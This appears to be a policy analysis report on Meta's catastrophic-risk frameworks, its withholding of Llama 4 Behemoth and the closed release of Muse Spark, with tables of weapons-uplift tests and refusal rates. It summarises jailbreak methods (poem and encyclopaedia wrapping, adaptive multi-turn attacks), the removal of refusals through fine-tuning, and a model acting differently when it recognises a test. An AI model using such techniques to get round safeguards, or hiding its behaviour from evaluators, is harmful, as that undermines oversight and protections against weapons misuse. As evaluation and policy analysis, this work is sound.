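| Chemical and biological 2 | Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons similar to known agents | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty |
| Chemical and biological 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | The same proficiency, plus use of biological design software |

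For each catastrophic outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios. Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to the outcome, such as a small group carrying out complex laboratory procedures. Meta reasons that if a model can't enable attackers to complete that part, it can't bring about the outcome. Meta then assigns the model to one of three risk thresholds.

| Risk threshold | Condition | What Meta must do |
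|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Meta may release it, with safeguards that suit the form of release |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario | Keep it from outsiders, limit access to a core research team, and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |

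A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

Meta tests an early version of a model for the abilities in its scenarios, and typically tests again near the end of training. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests, or requires more safeguards. Meta sets no numerical pass marks because, it wrote, the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to define uplift in definitive numbers. Experts and senior managers decide how much uplift counts as significant.

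The risk also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta distinguishes between using a model only inside the company or its products, giving it to a few trusted partners, and publishing the weights. Some of the safeguards it lists, such as filtering out misuse, work only while Meta controls access, so a model could be acceptable to offer through an API but too risky to publish.

### Objections to the framework

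The Center for AI Policy, which had criticised Meta's testing of Llama 3.1, welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release. But it complained that Meta's framework covered only misuse by people and left out catastrophes that AI agents might cause on their own.

It also found "uniquely" unclear on whether Meta's model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Taken literally, Meta's definition implies that it would not, because the scenario could then occur without Meta's model. Under that reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count as unique.

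The Center also complained that the wording required a model to show all the abilities a scenario needs. That is true of the tests for the critical threshold, but it is less of a problem for the high threshold, which a model can reach by greatly improving an attacker's performance on key tasks. A high rating is enough to block a release, so the strict test for "critical" matters less to the question of Behemoth than it first appears.

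To measure uplift, Meta compares people using the model with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. In 2024 Zuckerberg proposed comparing Llama with a search engine. Including other AI models is a sensible way to measure the difference one more release would make, but it raises the baseline whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Several developers could each go slightly beyond the last model and together make attacks much easier, without any one release providing "significant" uplift.

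Meta doesn't seem to have answered the Center directly, but it argued in the framework that judging outcomes avoids overstating the risk from an ability that also has good uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a similar argument in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), warning that thresholds based only on capabilities may miss how people would use a system after its release. This is a reasonable defence of the general approach, but it doesn't settle what "uniquely" means. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" in the framework's 2026 successor.

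### Whether Behemoth could have reached the high threshold

The framework probably covered Behemoth, though its wording is inconsistent. The introduction includes models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the glossary includes only those that exceed them. Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat leading closed models on several science benchmarks, so it could hardly have argued that the framework didn't apply.

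Behemoth also did well on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. This suggests it had at least some of the knowledge that Meta listed among the abilities to watch for under its first chemical and biological outcome. But Maverick and DeepSeek's R1 scored only two to four points lower, and anyone could download both. Behemoth's uplift had to be significant compared with what people could already do with models like these, and such a small lead on an exam is weak evidence that it was.

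Behemoth might have been better than its scores suggest at something more dangerous, such as interpreting images from a failed experiment. R1 couldn't read images, though Maverick could. Meta published no results showing whether Behemoth was better at such tasks.

A better argument for caution is that outsiders might have made Behemoth much stronger. Meta's framework requires its testers to allow for tools and software that an attacker could add to a model. With the weights, a skilled group could also have trained Behemoth to reason for longer, and a model of that size might have improved a lot. But this would have taken a large cluster of processors and a good engineering team. Meta had needed to rebuild its software just to fine-tune the model. A state could have managed it, but the small, low-skilled groups in the first chemical and biological outcome almost certainly could not have. The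 framework lets Meta consider an attacker's access to computing power.

On the public evidence, then, a high rating for Behemoth was possible but unlikely.

### What a safety decision would have left behind

If Meta had held Behemoth back under its framework, it might have published a risk rating, test results or a statement that its safeguards were inadequate. It might also have given the model to a few outside testers. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how much a company can publish about such a decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was applying stricter safeguards because the model might help people develop weapons. It described those safeguards in a 25-page report and devoted 36 pages of the model card to tests for severe risks.

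Meta published nothing comparable about Behemoth.

| Possible sign of a safety decision | Scout and Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | None published | None published |
| Results of catastrophic-risk tests | A general conclusion on cyberattacks, no figures | None published |
| Statement that safeguards were inadequate | None | None |
| Outside testers | None named | None named |

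The safeguards section of Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, describes methods Meta used across its models, including GOAT, an automated system that imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. Meta didn't give a risk level for any of the models, and the only reason it offered for not releasing Behemoth was that training had not finished.

Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page reproduces most of the Llama 4 model card, which covers only the two released models. The card's section on critical risks says that Meta used expert-designed tests to find out whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but it doesn't give the results or a general conclusion. On cyberattacks, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's finding that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic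 cyber outcomes". Meta may not have meant to include Behemoth in "Llama 4 models", but if it did, the finding would be a reason to release it.

Meta published no risk rating for Behemoth, but it didn't publish one for Scout or Maverick either, so the missing rating is weak evidence that Meta withheld Behemoth for safety reasons. In its framework, Meta mentions sharing information through model cards and research papers but does not promise to publish ratings. Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for disclosing its risk thresholds but none for disclosing the results of its risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute found "minimal details" and no quantitative results on weapons or cyberattacks. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that the Llama 4 safety report was too short and lacked detail.

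Meta had been more open about the 405B, publishing accounts of both uplift studies. The OSAI Index could not find a research paper for Llama 4. Companies normally publish a model card when they release a model, so they may never write one for a model they don't release.

We can infer even less from the absence of outside testers, because under the framework Meta would have restricted a high-risk model to its core research team. A dangerous Behemoth might therefore have had fewer outside testers than a safe one.

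There are still some reasons to think Meta would have mentioned a safety problem. When it delayed the 34B version of Llama 2, it said it had lacked time for red-teaming. investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025) and other outlets relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of performance problems with Behemoth. Saying the model was too powerful to release would have been much more flattering to Meta. The insiders who told reporters about the poor results also had no obvious reason to keep quiet about a danger.

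How much weight to give the silence depends on how likely Meta was to stay silent if it did have a safety reason. In terms of odds:

odds of a safety reason after the silence = odds before × P(silence if there was a safety reason) / P(silence if there was none)

Meta's silence lowers the probability that safety was an important reason, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts by giving a safety reason a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4). They think Meta would have kept such a reason private half the time, and would certainly have said nothing if there was no such reason. The silence then lowers the chance to about 11% (odds of 1 to 8).

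An ordinary safety problem is harder to rule out than a catastrophic one. The framework doesn't cover everything Meta tests for. Behemoth might have given too many unacceptable answers, as the 34B chat model did. No public evidence suggests this, and Meta could have fixed such a problem with more fine-tuning.

### The "Personal Superintelligence" letter

Zuckerberg came closest to giving a safety reason in his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan thought the letter suggested that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg had presented openness as necessary for a good future with AI.

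The caution in the 2025 letter takes up two sentences. Just before them, Zuckerberg says that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, and just after them, he says that a free society requires empowering people. Most of the letter describes his plan for a personal AI that knows its user well and runs on devices such as glasses. He doesn't mention Behemoth or Llama.

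Zuckerberg doesn't say what the safety concerns are either. Nolan included the possibility that AI becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", but Zuckerberg uses that phrase in a later paragraph, to contrast his plan with the idea of using superintelligence mainly to automate work. That worry is about how people will use AI, and publishing a model's weights wouldn't obviously make it worse.

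The warning was also about AI that, by Zuckerberg's own account, nobody had built yet. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and on the earnings call that day he defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Behemoth fell far short of that, and it didn't clearly outperform a model that DeepSeek had released openly in January.

One part of the letter could apply to models that Meta already had. Zuckerberg opened by saying that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". On the call, he cited teams that had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm. He didn't say which Llama 4 model they used, so it could have been Behemoth. But he said this was happening only in low volume and presented it to investors as good news. If Meta had considered this dangerous, it would have had to worry about Scout and Maverick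 too, since outsiders could adapt those models in similar ways.

### The earnings call of 30 July

According to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Douglas Anmuth asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed. Zuckerberg said it had not particularly. He said Meta had never published everything and that he expected it to keep releasing leading open models. The spokesperson had told the New York Times much the same two weeks earlier.

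He then said that some models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and that Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether publishing them was helpful or mainly benefited competitors. He also said that different safety concerns would arise "as you approach real superintelligence", and referred to his letter.

The remark about size fits Behemoth well, since it was by far the largest model Meta had announced. Zuckerberg had told Patel in April that Meta was trying to work out how an average developer could use it. His answer then was that developers could distill it, and he still talked as if a release was coming. By the end of July he was using the same difficulty as an argument for possibly not publishing. Behemoth's size hadn't changed in the meantime, but the New York Times had reported that his new lab was discussing whether to abandon the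 model.

Even so, he was talking about a type of model and did not name Behemoth. He said Meta "would kind of wrestle with" the choice, which doesn't sound like a decision it had already made. His point about competitors also makes most sense for a model they would want, so it fits the commercial case for keeping future models closed better than it fits Behemoth, which had reportedly disappointed its own developers.

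The safety remark fits Behemoth much less well. Zuckerberg tied it to superintelligence, as he had in the letter, and discussed the practical problems of very large models separately. If he had thought Behemoth was dangerous, he could easily have said so there.

Later in the call, Citi analyst Ronald Josey asked how the next models would encourage people to use Meta AI, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg replied that he wouldn't go very deeply into Meta's plans. He talked about moving from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1 and about the benefits of regular updates, but didn't mention Behemoth.

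This was nearly four months after he had called Behemoth the highest-performing base model in the world. In his prepared remarks, he said Meta's next generation of models would "push the frontier in the next year or so". He listed Llama 4.1 and 4.2 as work in progress but again left out Behemoth. The omission suggests that he no longer wanted to promote the model, but it doesn't prove that Meta had dropped it, because public companies have good reason to be careful about unreleased products when they talk to investors.

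### The EU AI Act

Regulation could have given Meta another reason to hold Behemoth back. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains that a model falls into that group if training it took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and ensuring cybersecurity, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

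The table applies that line to the compute estimates from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU line | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | about 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 | No |

Behemoth exceeds the Act's compute threshold even on the lowest estimate of its training data, which gives the same compute as the 405B. Within the Llama 4 family, Meta released the two models below the threshold and withheld the one above it. The release of the 405B suggests this was not a legal strategy, because that model was also well above the threshold and Meta published it when the Act was already final.

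The comparison with the 405B is imperfect because the EU AI Act treats models differently depending on when they were released. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market. Meta therefore had three years after releasing the 405B to comply. It would have had about two for Behemoth if it had released the model in April or June 2025, as the Wall Street Journal said it had planned. Meta gave up that extra time by postponing the release to the autumn. If European law had been its main concern, it would have had reason to release Behemoth before August.

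The law might still have made Meta less willing to rescue the model after that date. Publishing the weights would not have exempted Meta, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Meta might not have qualified anyway, since the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the Llama 4 licence. Some of the duties are also harder to meet for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it or supervise its use.

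But Meta would have had the same duties if it had offered a closed Behemoth in Europe. The Act could give Meta a reason to keep the model out of the EU, and Meta had already tried to do that with the Llama 4 licence, which excludes people and companies based there. The licence still lets Europeans use products that other companies build with Llama, so the restriction might not have removed every legal risk. But it shows that Meta was willing to publish weights for people outside the EU when European law was a problem.

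On 18 July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* gave Llama as an example of such a model. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

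Kaplan was objecting to the code in general, and his published remarks don't mention Behemoth. Refusing to sign the code didn't exempt Meta from the AI Act. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported that Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, had already criticised Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation" in the summer of 2024, around the time Meta published the 405B. The EU released the final code in July 2025, about two months after the Journal reported that Behemoth was late because Meta's engineers could not improve it enough.

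## April 2026: Muse Spark is kept closed and a safety reason is given

On 8 April 2026, a year after announcing Behemoth, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private. Meta published a risk rating for Muse Spark and the test results behind it, which it had not done for Behemoth. Alexandr Wang later gave those risks as the reason for not releasing the weights.

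### A closed model built for Meta's products

Muse Spark is a reasoning model, a type Meta did not have when it announced Behemoth. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta described it as "small and fast by design" and built for Meta's own products. People could use it immediately in the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks. Outside those products, only selected partners had access, through a private API preview.

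Meta explained its new methods in a technical post also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). It had trained a series of small models to measure how performance rose with compute, and estimated that its new recipe needed less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick's to reach the same performance. It planned to validate each generation before training a larger one. SemiAnalysis had blamed Behemoth's failure partly on a lack of such preparation. Meta also said it was developing larger models but, unlike with Behemoth, published no scores for them.

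Meta wrote that it hoped to "open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg said on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios report that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Neither launch post gave a date for an open release or a reason for keeping the current weights private. Meta came closest to giving a reason in the technical post, where it said the model was within safe margins "given its deployment context".

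### What changed in the framework

Meta revised its catastrophic-risk policy the day before the launch. The new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, kept the three risk thresholds of the 2025 version but changed the tests and their consequences.

| Risk threshold | Test in 2026 | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
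| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The change at the high threshold is smaller than it looks, because Meta already had to try to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk under the 2025 framework. The change at the critical threshold is more serious. Meta previously said it would stop developing a model that reached this threshold, but now it may continue if it judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

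A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. This definition largely resolves the Center for AI Policy's complaint about the word "uniquely", since two equally dangerous models can both be material factors. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains only in one of the two ways a model can be rated critical.

The Center had also complained that Meta ignored catastrophes that AI agents might cause on their own. The new framework adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta concentrates on two ways this could begin. It might become unable to judge a model before deployment, for example because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or unable to monitor the model in use. Meta thinks loss of control may be about as likely with a model used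 only inside the company as with a published one, so keeping the weights private would do little to prevent it.

Meta also promised a preparedness report setting out its tests, ratings and reasons for each frontier model it releases, whether open or closed. The definition of a frontier model now includes any model likely to exceed Meta's existing ones in a risk area, which Behemoth probably would have done. But the promise covers only releases, so even under the 2026 rules Meta could have shelved Behemoth without publishing a report.

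Meta still lists open release as an option in the framework and counts sharing weights as one way to make AI more transparent. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it said the same standards apply to open models, controlled API access and closed models. However, it assumes different attackers for each. Someone attacking a hosted model can try any prompt or automated trick, while someone with the weights can also train the model further. Meta therefore says it will train a model further in the dangerous subject before releasing it openly, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. If Meta later opens a closed model, it must update the preparedness report.

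### The chemical and biological tests

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. For instance, the model completed none of ten test attacks that required breaking into several connected machines. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario if released without safeguards, so it rated the unprotected model high.

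Part of the evidence came from tests of ordinary but sensitive science. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. That was well above the human expert baseline and nearly twice Maverick's 26.1%.

Meta also tested whether the model could help with the steps where attackers usually fail. It worked with Faculty, an outside firm, on 44 tasks covering chemical weapons, biological weapons, and practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. The testers used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training, and changed the model's instructions to overcome its remaining refusals. Another AI model marked the answers against a scoring guide written by experts. Meta called a result "possibly enabling" if the answers averaged at least half the available points, and "likely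 enabling" at 70%.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed to at least the "possibly enabling" standard. The three comparison models are open-weight. Meta did not name them, but it described Model A as close to the best available.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, helpful-only | 10 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
| Open-weight Model A | 8 of 15 | 9 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
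| Open-weight Model B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 13 |
| Open-weight Model C | 0 of 13 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 6 |

(Model C's totals are lower because Meta excluded tasks it refused. For Muse Spark's biological result, Meta's text gives 53%, but its chart and summary table give 50%, or 8 of 16.)

The scores may understate the danger, since the models had no internet access or other tools. They may also overstate it, since an answer could score well despite a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The experts had listed these critical failures for each task but disagreed about how to define them, so Meta left them out of the reported results. Model A also marked all the answers and might have favoured its own.

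Meta also didn't report a trial with human participants like its weapons study for Llama 3. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers. Their review and the scores justify caution, but don't show how much an actual group of attackers would gain.

### How Meta measured the safeguards

Meta rated the model as high risk without safeguards, so it had to show that its safeguards lowered the risk. Its main published evidence is how often Meta AI, the finished product, refused dangerous requests.

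| Share of requests refused | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% | 21.2% |
| Sensitive virology questions | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Sensitive questions on human pathogens | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 86.6% |

BioTIER is a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and research that could be misused. The virology and pathogen questions come from broader science tests, in which the organisation SecureBio had marked the questions a model should refuse. Meta wrote the chemical test itself.

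The comparison somewhat favors Meta because Meta AI was tested with all its product-level protections, while the American competitors were tested through their APIs, which may lack protections those companies add to their own apps. Still, 98% is far above the 80% that Meta's framework gives as an example of an acceptable BioTIER result.

Meta also tried five standard ways of getting round refusals, such as putting a request into a poem or surrounding it with encyclopaedia text. Meta AI's refusal rate on BioTIER never fell below 92.6%, compared with the framework's example standard of 40%. But these attacks used fixed templates and did not adapt to the answers, as a real attacker can.

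Adaptive attacks worked better in a separate, general test of prohibited requests. Over several turns of conversation, they succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test did not focus on weapons and left out Meta AI's extra protections, so the 44.6% figure is not a measure of how often a weapons request would get through. But the results show that fixed attacks are too easy a test. Meta planned to add more attacks to its chemical and biological evaluations and to look into using adaptive ones.

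### Why the same model can pass as a service and fail as weights

The high rating describes what the model can do. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an updated version of the model, defines the high threshold in terms of capabilities. Residual risk also depends on the safeguards and the form of release, and publishing the weights weakens or removes most of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | On Meta's own service | After Meta publishes the weights |
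|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Makes the model less knowledgeable | Still helps, but attackers can train the material back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Blocks most direct requests | Attackers can train the refusals away |
| Filters around the model | Catch some requests and answers that the model misses | Attackers can run the model without them |
| Monitoring users | Lets Meta spot and deter people who keep trying | Meta cannot see what users do |
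| Repairing weaknesses | Meta can update the service for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |

Monitoring matters because even a small failure rate adds up. Suppose a dangerous request has a 7% chance of getting through and someone makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once will often fail again. But a hosted service can notice repeated attempts and stop them, while someone running the model on their own hardware can keep trying for as long as they like, and would probably remove the model's refusals first.

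Without those refusals, the published model would behave much like the helpful-only version Meta tested. Meta had rated that level of capability as high risk, and its framework requires the risk to be moderate or lower before release. Publishing Muse Spark's weights would probably have broken Meta's own rules unless the company had found a safeguard that could survive further training.

Meta did not assess malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The assessment also covered the model only in Meta's own products, not through an API, and Meta put off a full study of whether highly skilled groups could use the model to develop new biological weapons. The moderate rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk of an open release, and the case against an open release is inferred from the tests on the unprotected model.

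Later versions were also closed at first. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses a Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the residual risk in Meta AI as moderate or lower. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July.

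### Wang's explanation

Wang linked these findings to the closed release in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. According to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which relayed the remark, Meta kept the model proprietary because it could not safely contain those risks in an open release. Wang also said that other laboratories were facing the same problem as their models grew.

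Wang had discussed the model in May on Core Memory's podcast, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). SuanNi's written summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, gives a similar safety reason for keeping it closed. According to the summary, Wang joined Meta directly because of the state of Llama 4, which he thought showed that the company had fallen behind the leading developers. His complaint was about performance, and he took over Meta's models while Behemoth was still unreleased.

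As chief AI officer, Wang knew the safety findings first-hand. Under the new framework, he and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's rating, and both were key decision-makers for Muse Spark. He therefore had a large say in a safety judgement that supported keeping the model closed, and Bloomberg's sources had described him months earlier as an advocate of closed models.

### Safety and commercial motives

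The timing suggests that safety was not Meta's only reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Wang's group reportedly discussed a closed successor to Behemoth in July 2025, around the time Meta began the rebuild that led to Muse Spark. The group could not have had safety results for a model it had not yet trained. By December, Bloomberg was reporting that Meta might keep its next model closed so it could sell access.

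Muse Spark also fits the business exception to open release that Zuckerberg described to Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, for a model that had become more of the product. Meta built Muse Spark into its apps, and the model's new features included a shopping mode that drew on posts from creators and brands. Publishing the weights would have helped competitors offer a similar assistant, although without Meta's data.

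The safety finding could still be true. Meta could have kept the model closed for commercial reasons without rating its risk high, as companies often do. But it published a rating that required it to provide and test safeguards, along with several unflattering results. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4 nearly a year earlier, so it is quite plausible that Meta's first competitive reasoning model would reach the same level.

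It is harder to judge how much danger an open release would have added. On Meta's weapons tasks, open-weight Model A did about as well as Muse Spark. It completed two fewer chemical tasks and one more biological task to the "possibly enabling" standard, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Anyone determined enough to retrain Muse Spark could already have downloaded Model A.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 41.6% on the virology test, only moderately behind Muse Spark's 49.7%. On five more complex tasks using biological design software, it averaged 43.1, against 46.2 for Muse Spark. It also refused none of the sensitive virology questions, so an attacker would not have needed to retrain it to get answers.

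Under its 2025 framework, Meta measured a model's uplift against what people could already do with the internet and existing AI models. By that standard, it could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what Model A already offered, and so was safe to publish. The new framework still describes uplift studies this way, but it bases the rating on whether the model is a material factor in an attack. A model can be a material factor even when an equally capable one is freely available.

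The new test makes sense as a rule for the whole industry, because small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up. Muse Spark might also have turned out more dangerous than Model A in practice. It can interpret images, it did better than Kimi on several laboratory tests, and nobody outside Meta knows how much it would improve with further training. Meta could not have withdrawn the weights after publishing them, so it had good reason not to assume that the difference would stay small.

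But if Model A was already available, keeping Muse Spark closed probably prevented little immediate harm. Wang's explanation is credible as an application of Meta's policy but less convincing as a full account of the decision. Safety findings may have settled the matter for a company already leaning towards a closed model. Meta still published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open that October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

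The tests also provide some new evidence about Behemoth, because Meta ran several of them on Maverick. Besides its much lower virology score, Maverick scored zero on three of the five biological design tasks. Behemoth had beaten Maverick by only about four points on graduate-level science questions. If its lead in practical biology was similarly small, Behemoth was much less capable in that area than the model that Meta rated high a year later. Meta did not publish Behemoth's results on these tests, and a version trained to reason might have done much better.

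## August to October 2026: Meta publishes weights again but keeps its strongest models closed

On 10 August 2026, four months after launching Muse Spark as a closed model, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller relative. The same day it published an essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*, and promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) put it. Meta did not do so until mid-October, and in the meantime it launched three more capable models without publishing their weights.

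| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Not published, no decision at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Not published |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Published under Meta's own licence |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Constantin reported that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, so it can run on a good personal computer. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit the number of users or forbid particular uses, so the Open Source Initiative's complaints about Llama's terms don't apply to it. Distillation let Meta share some of Muse Spark's ability without releasing Muse Spark's weights, much as it had published Maverick but not Behemoth.

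### What Zuckerberg kept from the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg's main safety argument is still that powerful AI is safest when many people have it, because they can keep each other in check. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same about computer security. One person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses.

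He still expects governments to have an advantage over criminals because they have more computing power. He now adds that defenders will sometimes have "more advanced models as well", which allows for withholding the best models from the public, at least for a while. He proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can repair critical systems before the public release.

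Biological weapons were the weak point of this argument in 2024, when Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel he wasn't sure that everything worked like computer security. In the essay he recommends humility because there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to control the physical materials and approve new cures faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples emerge.

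The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when would-be attackers had no capable AI to help them. They may have lacked skill as much as motive. Waiting for examples of harm is also a much better plan for a hosted model than for an open one, which Meta couldn't recall after an attack.

Zuckerberg gives more space than before to competition with China. He wants American open models to be the best in the world and complains that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. He also defends distillation, saying that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use distillation to copy American models.

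### What he dropped

Most of the practical case for open weights, such as control over one's data and independence from suppliers, is missing from the essay. Zuckerberg mostly describes a personal agent that Meta will offer free or cheaply to billions of people. For privacy, he promises a mode in which even Meta cannot see what users tell it. (Such a mode could also make it harder for Meta to spot people who keep making dangerous requests, which was one of its safeguards for Muse Spark.)

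So Zuckerberg has changed what he means by distributing AI widely. Everyone could have a superintelligent lawyer that runs on Meta's servers, where Meta could alter or withdraw it. That would be better than one person having the only copy, but it would give people much less independence than a model they can run themselves. In the 2024 letter, quoted in Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", but he now calls it "a positive and important force".

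He also dropped his 2024 explanation of why openness suited Meta, which was that the company did not rely on selling access to models and that publishing the 405B would not give away much of a lead. By August 2026 he was planning an auction in which users would pay for extra computing power. In a passage about American leadership, he wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI, because people always want the most advanced models. The same reasoning gives a company good reason to keep its best model closed.

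Zuckerberg made a correspondingly modest commitment to open release, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its superintelligence lab was up and running. This suggests Meta had paused its open releases at least partly because of the reorganisation. He didn't mention any safety problem that Meta had since solved.

Zuckerberg attached a new condition that Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, because he didn't think he or anyone else should decide alone. This is more formal than anything he offered Patel in 2024. But he acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Directors may hesitate to overrule him if they can lose their seats when he votes against them.

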